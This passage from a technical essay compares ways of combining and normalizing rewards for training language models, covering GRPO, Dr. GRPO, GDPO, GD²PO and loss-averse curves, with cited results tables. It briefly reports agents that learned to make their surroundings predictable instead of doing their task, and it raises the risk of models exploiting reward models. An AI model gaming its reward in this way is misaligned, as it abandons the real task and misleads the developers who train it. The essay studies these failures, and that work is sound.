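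The transformation nevertheless worked in their test. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same Anthropic data and used a larger model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the larger model rated the transformed version better 75 percent of the time for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness. This result may not contradict the earlier failure of a fixed zero, because that test concerned helpfulness, used a different curve and trained different networks. The harmlessness network may also have learned similar values of b(x) for most prompts, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

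In a workshop version of their paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the curve. Removing the steeper slope below the threshold made the model evade questions, which severely reduced its helpfulness, but removing the flattening above the threshold barely changed the results. They chose the slope, threshold and curvature by searching a small grid on validation data, so a developer with a different reward model would have to search again.

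Curves of this kind also appear in work on low-impact agents. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, give an agent one value for its task and another for safety, transform both and add them. Their most successful curve is

f(x) = ln(cx + 1) for x > 0, and 1 − e^(−cx) otherwise.

The curve magnifies losses exponentially and compresses gains, by amounts that depend on the scale factor c. A loss of 1 outweighs a gain of 1 by a factor of 1.1 at c = 0.1, 2.5 at c = 1, and 82 at c = 5. The curve also needs a meaningful zero, which Smith and colleagues define as the value of taking no action. An AUP designer could provide one by applying the curve to Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅).

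They kept c at 1 and multiplied either the task values or the safety values by numbers from 0.01 to 100. In a plain sum, dividing the task values by 100 should have the same effect as multiplying the safety values by 100, since only their ratio matters. The scores, averaged over 5,000 episodes of learning and 100 repetitions in each of four gridworlds, confirm this for the plain sum but not for the curve:

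| Gridworld | Plain sum, task ÷ 100 | Plain sum, safety × 100 | Curve, task ÷ 100 | Curve, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.01 | 6.05 | 5.51 | −3.49 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.31 | 27.42 | 26.79 | 18.67 |
| Doors | 4.05 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 2.73 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | 10.82 | 10.86 | 10.86 | 3.76 |

Of the five scales for the safety values, the curve worked best with 1 for breakable bottles, 0.1 for doors and 10 for Sokoban. A designer who uses such a curve therefore has to choose a unit for each objective as well as the exchange rate between them.

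### Dividing by the spread of a group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean removes b(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, even if the unit differs from prompt to prompt. This normalization therefore does very well on the test of meaningfulness. It is also a form of the variance normalization proposed for comparing moral theories, applied to one decision at a time.

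The drawback is that every prompt with any difference between its answers' scores ends up with the same spread. Two answers with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as two answers with scores of 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, only the sign of the difference remains. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage", because the model learns to exploit tiny differences that may be noise. Equation 5 had a similar fault because it penalized the best action at the same rate regardless of the stakes.

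Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe the bias for rewards of 0 or 1. If a share p of the answers earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Applied to harmlessness, with groups of eight answers:

| | One harmful answer | Four harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
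| Reward minus mean, harmful answer | −0.875 | −0.5 |
| After division | −2.65 | −1 |
| Multiplied by | 3.0 | 2.0 |

For groups of 64 to 128, the factor for a single odd answer can reach about 10, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes nearly unanimous groups as the loudest. That is true of the single odd answer but not of the group as a whole. In a group of eight with one odd answer, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group. Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4.

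The division adds extra weight to a rare harmful answer, which a developer may welcome, but it would add the same weight to a single answer whose score differed from the others by only 0.01.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. It also omits the division by answer length, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. In their test, the wrong answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics questions did not keep getting longer. That improvement probably comes from the change to length, and because the experiment made both changes at once, it is weak evidence about the standard deviation.

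### When the coefficient cancels

Dividing by the group's spread can also make a penalty's coefficient meaningless. Suppose four answers all solve the task and earn a task reward of 1, but one incurs a safety penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. With λ = 0.01, the advantages are the same. The coefficient affects the result only if the answers also differ in task reward.

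*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which this made training fail. Language-model agents performed household tasks in a text-based environment, earning 10 for success and a small reward, with coefficient λ, for predicting their next observation well. Early in training, every attempt at a task often failed, so most of the reward differences within a group came from the prediction reward. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 with no trend, and the final success rate was at most 1 percent each time. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to that of agents without the prediction reward.

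*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same effect for groups in which all answers agree. This is a problem for anyone who sets a low λ because a harm score is unreliable, since the score's errors get full weight when the answers tie on everything else.

The model's own answers determine the divisor, so it changes during training. Each update treats the advantages as fixed numbers, so this differs from an agent planning to change its normalizer. But as the answers to a prompt become more alike, the divisor shrinks and the remaining differences count for more.

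### Normalizing each reward separately

With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them first and then divides the sum by its standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and a group of two answers, one of which earns neither reward. The other answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates.

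Separate normalization helps when two rewards conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do. Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and harmlessness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.1. The sums are 3, 3, 3 and 3.1. GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, which gives the last answer an advantage of 1.5, the largest possible in a group of four. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this problem as a reason for using GDPO. When each reward is normalized separately, the sums of the normalized scores are all within about 0.03 of zero before the batch step.

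The main experiments concern other rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for the right format. Averages over five runs were:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
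| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

They attribute the 0 percent to unstable training, but the units may also have contributed. Without division by each group's spread, the updates for format are comparatively weak, because a group that differs only in format has a spread of at most 1 point, while differences in correctness can reach 6. Dividing hides this mismatch.

They also found that weights don't reliably set priorities. In mathematics, halving the weight on a reward for short answers hardly changed how often answers were too long, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This change raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, but also raised its share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A developer could similarly reward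 helpfulness only in harmless answers, but that requires a harm threshold, which a Bradley–Terry score doesn't provide.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, tested GDPO on usefulness and harmlessness directly. They also introduced a filter that drops an answer from training if it is above the group's average on one reward and below it on the other. Their scores on prompts from an Anthropic dataset were:

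| Method | Llama 3B, useful | Llama 3B, harmless | Qwen 7B, useful | Qwen 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.56 | 5.85 | 4.24 | 5.47 |
| GDPO | 4.59 | 5.80 | 4.41 | 5.62 |
| GDPO with the filter | 4.67 | 5.86 | 4.50 | 5.71 |

Separate normalization improved the larger model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores but made the smaller model slightly less harmless. The filter gave the best scores in every column, though mostly by small margins. Any b(x) cancels in these comparisons because all methods answered the same prompts. But the reward models that produced the scores also guided training, so the table can't show whether the trained models learned to exploit them.

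The filter is worrying because it removes answers that are both unusually useful and unusually harmful from the update, and safety training should discourage exactly those answers. Harmlessness didn't decline on average here, but an average can hide rare, serious cases.

GDPO also keeps GRPO's original fault of making small differences count as much as large ones, now for each reward. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe. One answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0 and 0.51. The plain sum favours the first answer. GDPO gives the two differences equal size, so they cancel, and the model learns nothing from the good recipe because the other answer scored 0.01 higher for harmlessness. The filter would drop both answers.

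A developer could avoid this by subtracting the mean within each group but dividing each reward by its typical spread over the whole batch. Both b(x) and the overall unit would still cancel, and the harmlessness of bread recipes would have little influence. But the batch's spread also shrinks as the model becomes more harmless. Measuring the spread once before training would prevent that, though the developer would have to measure it again after replacing the reward model, as with a stored reference action.

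*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, treats safety as a hard constraint instead of including it in the sum, and replaces the other rewards with their ranks within the group. Ranks discard the size of differences, but the constraint ensures that no gain on another reward can offset a safety violation. If the safety signal were a Bradley–Terry score, the developer would need a separate cut-off for each prompt, such as the score of a refusal.
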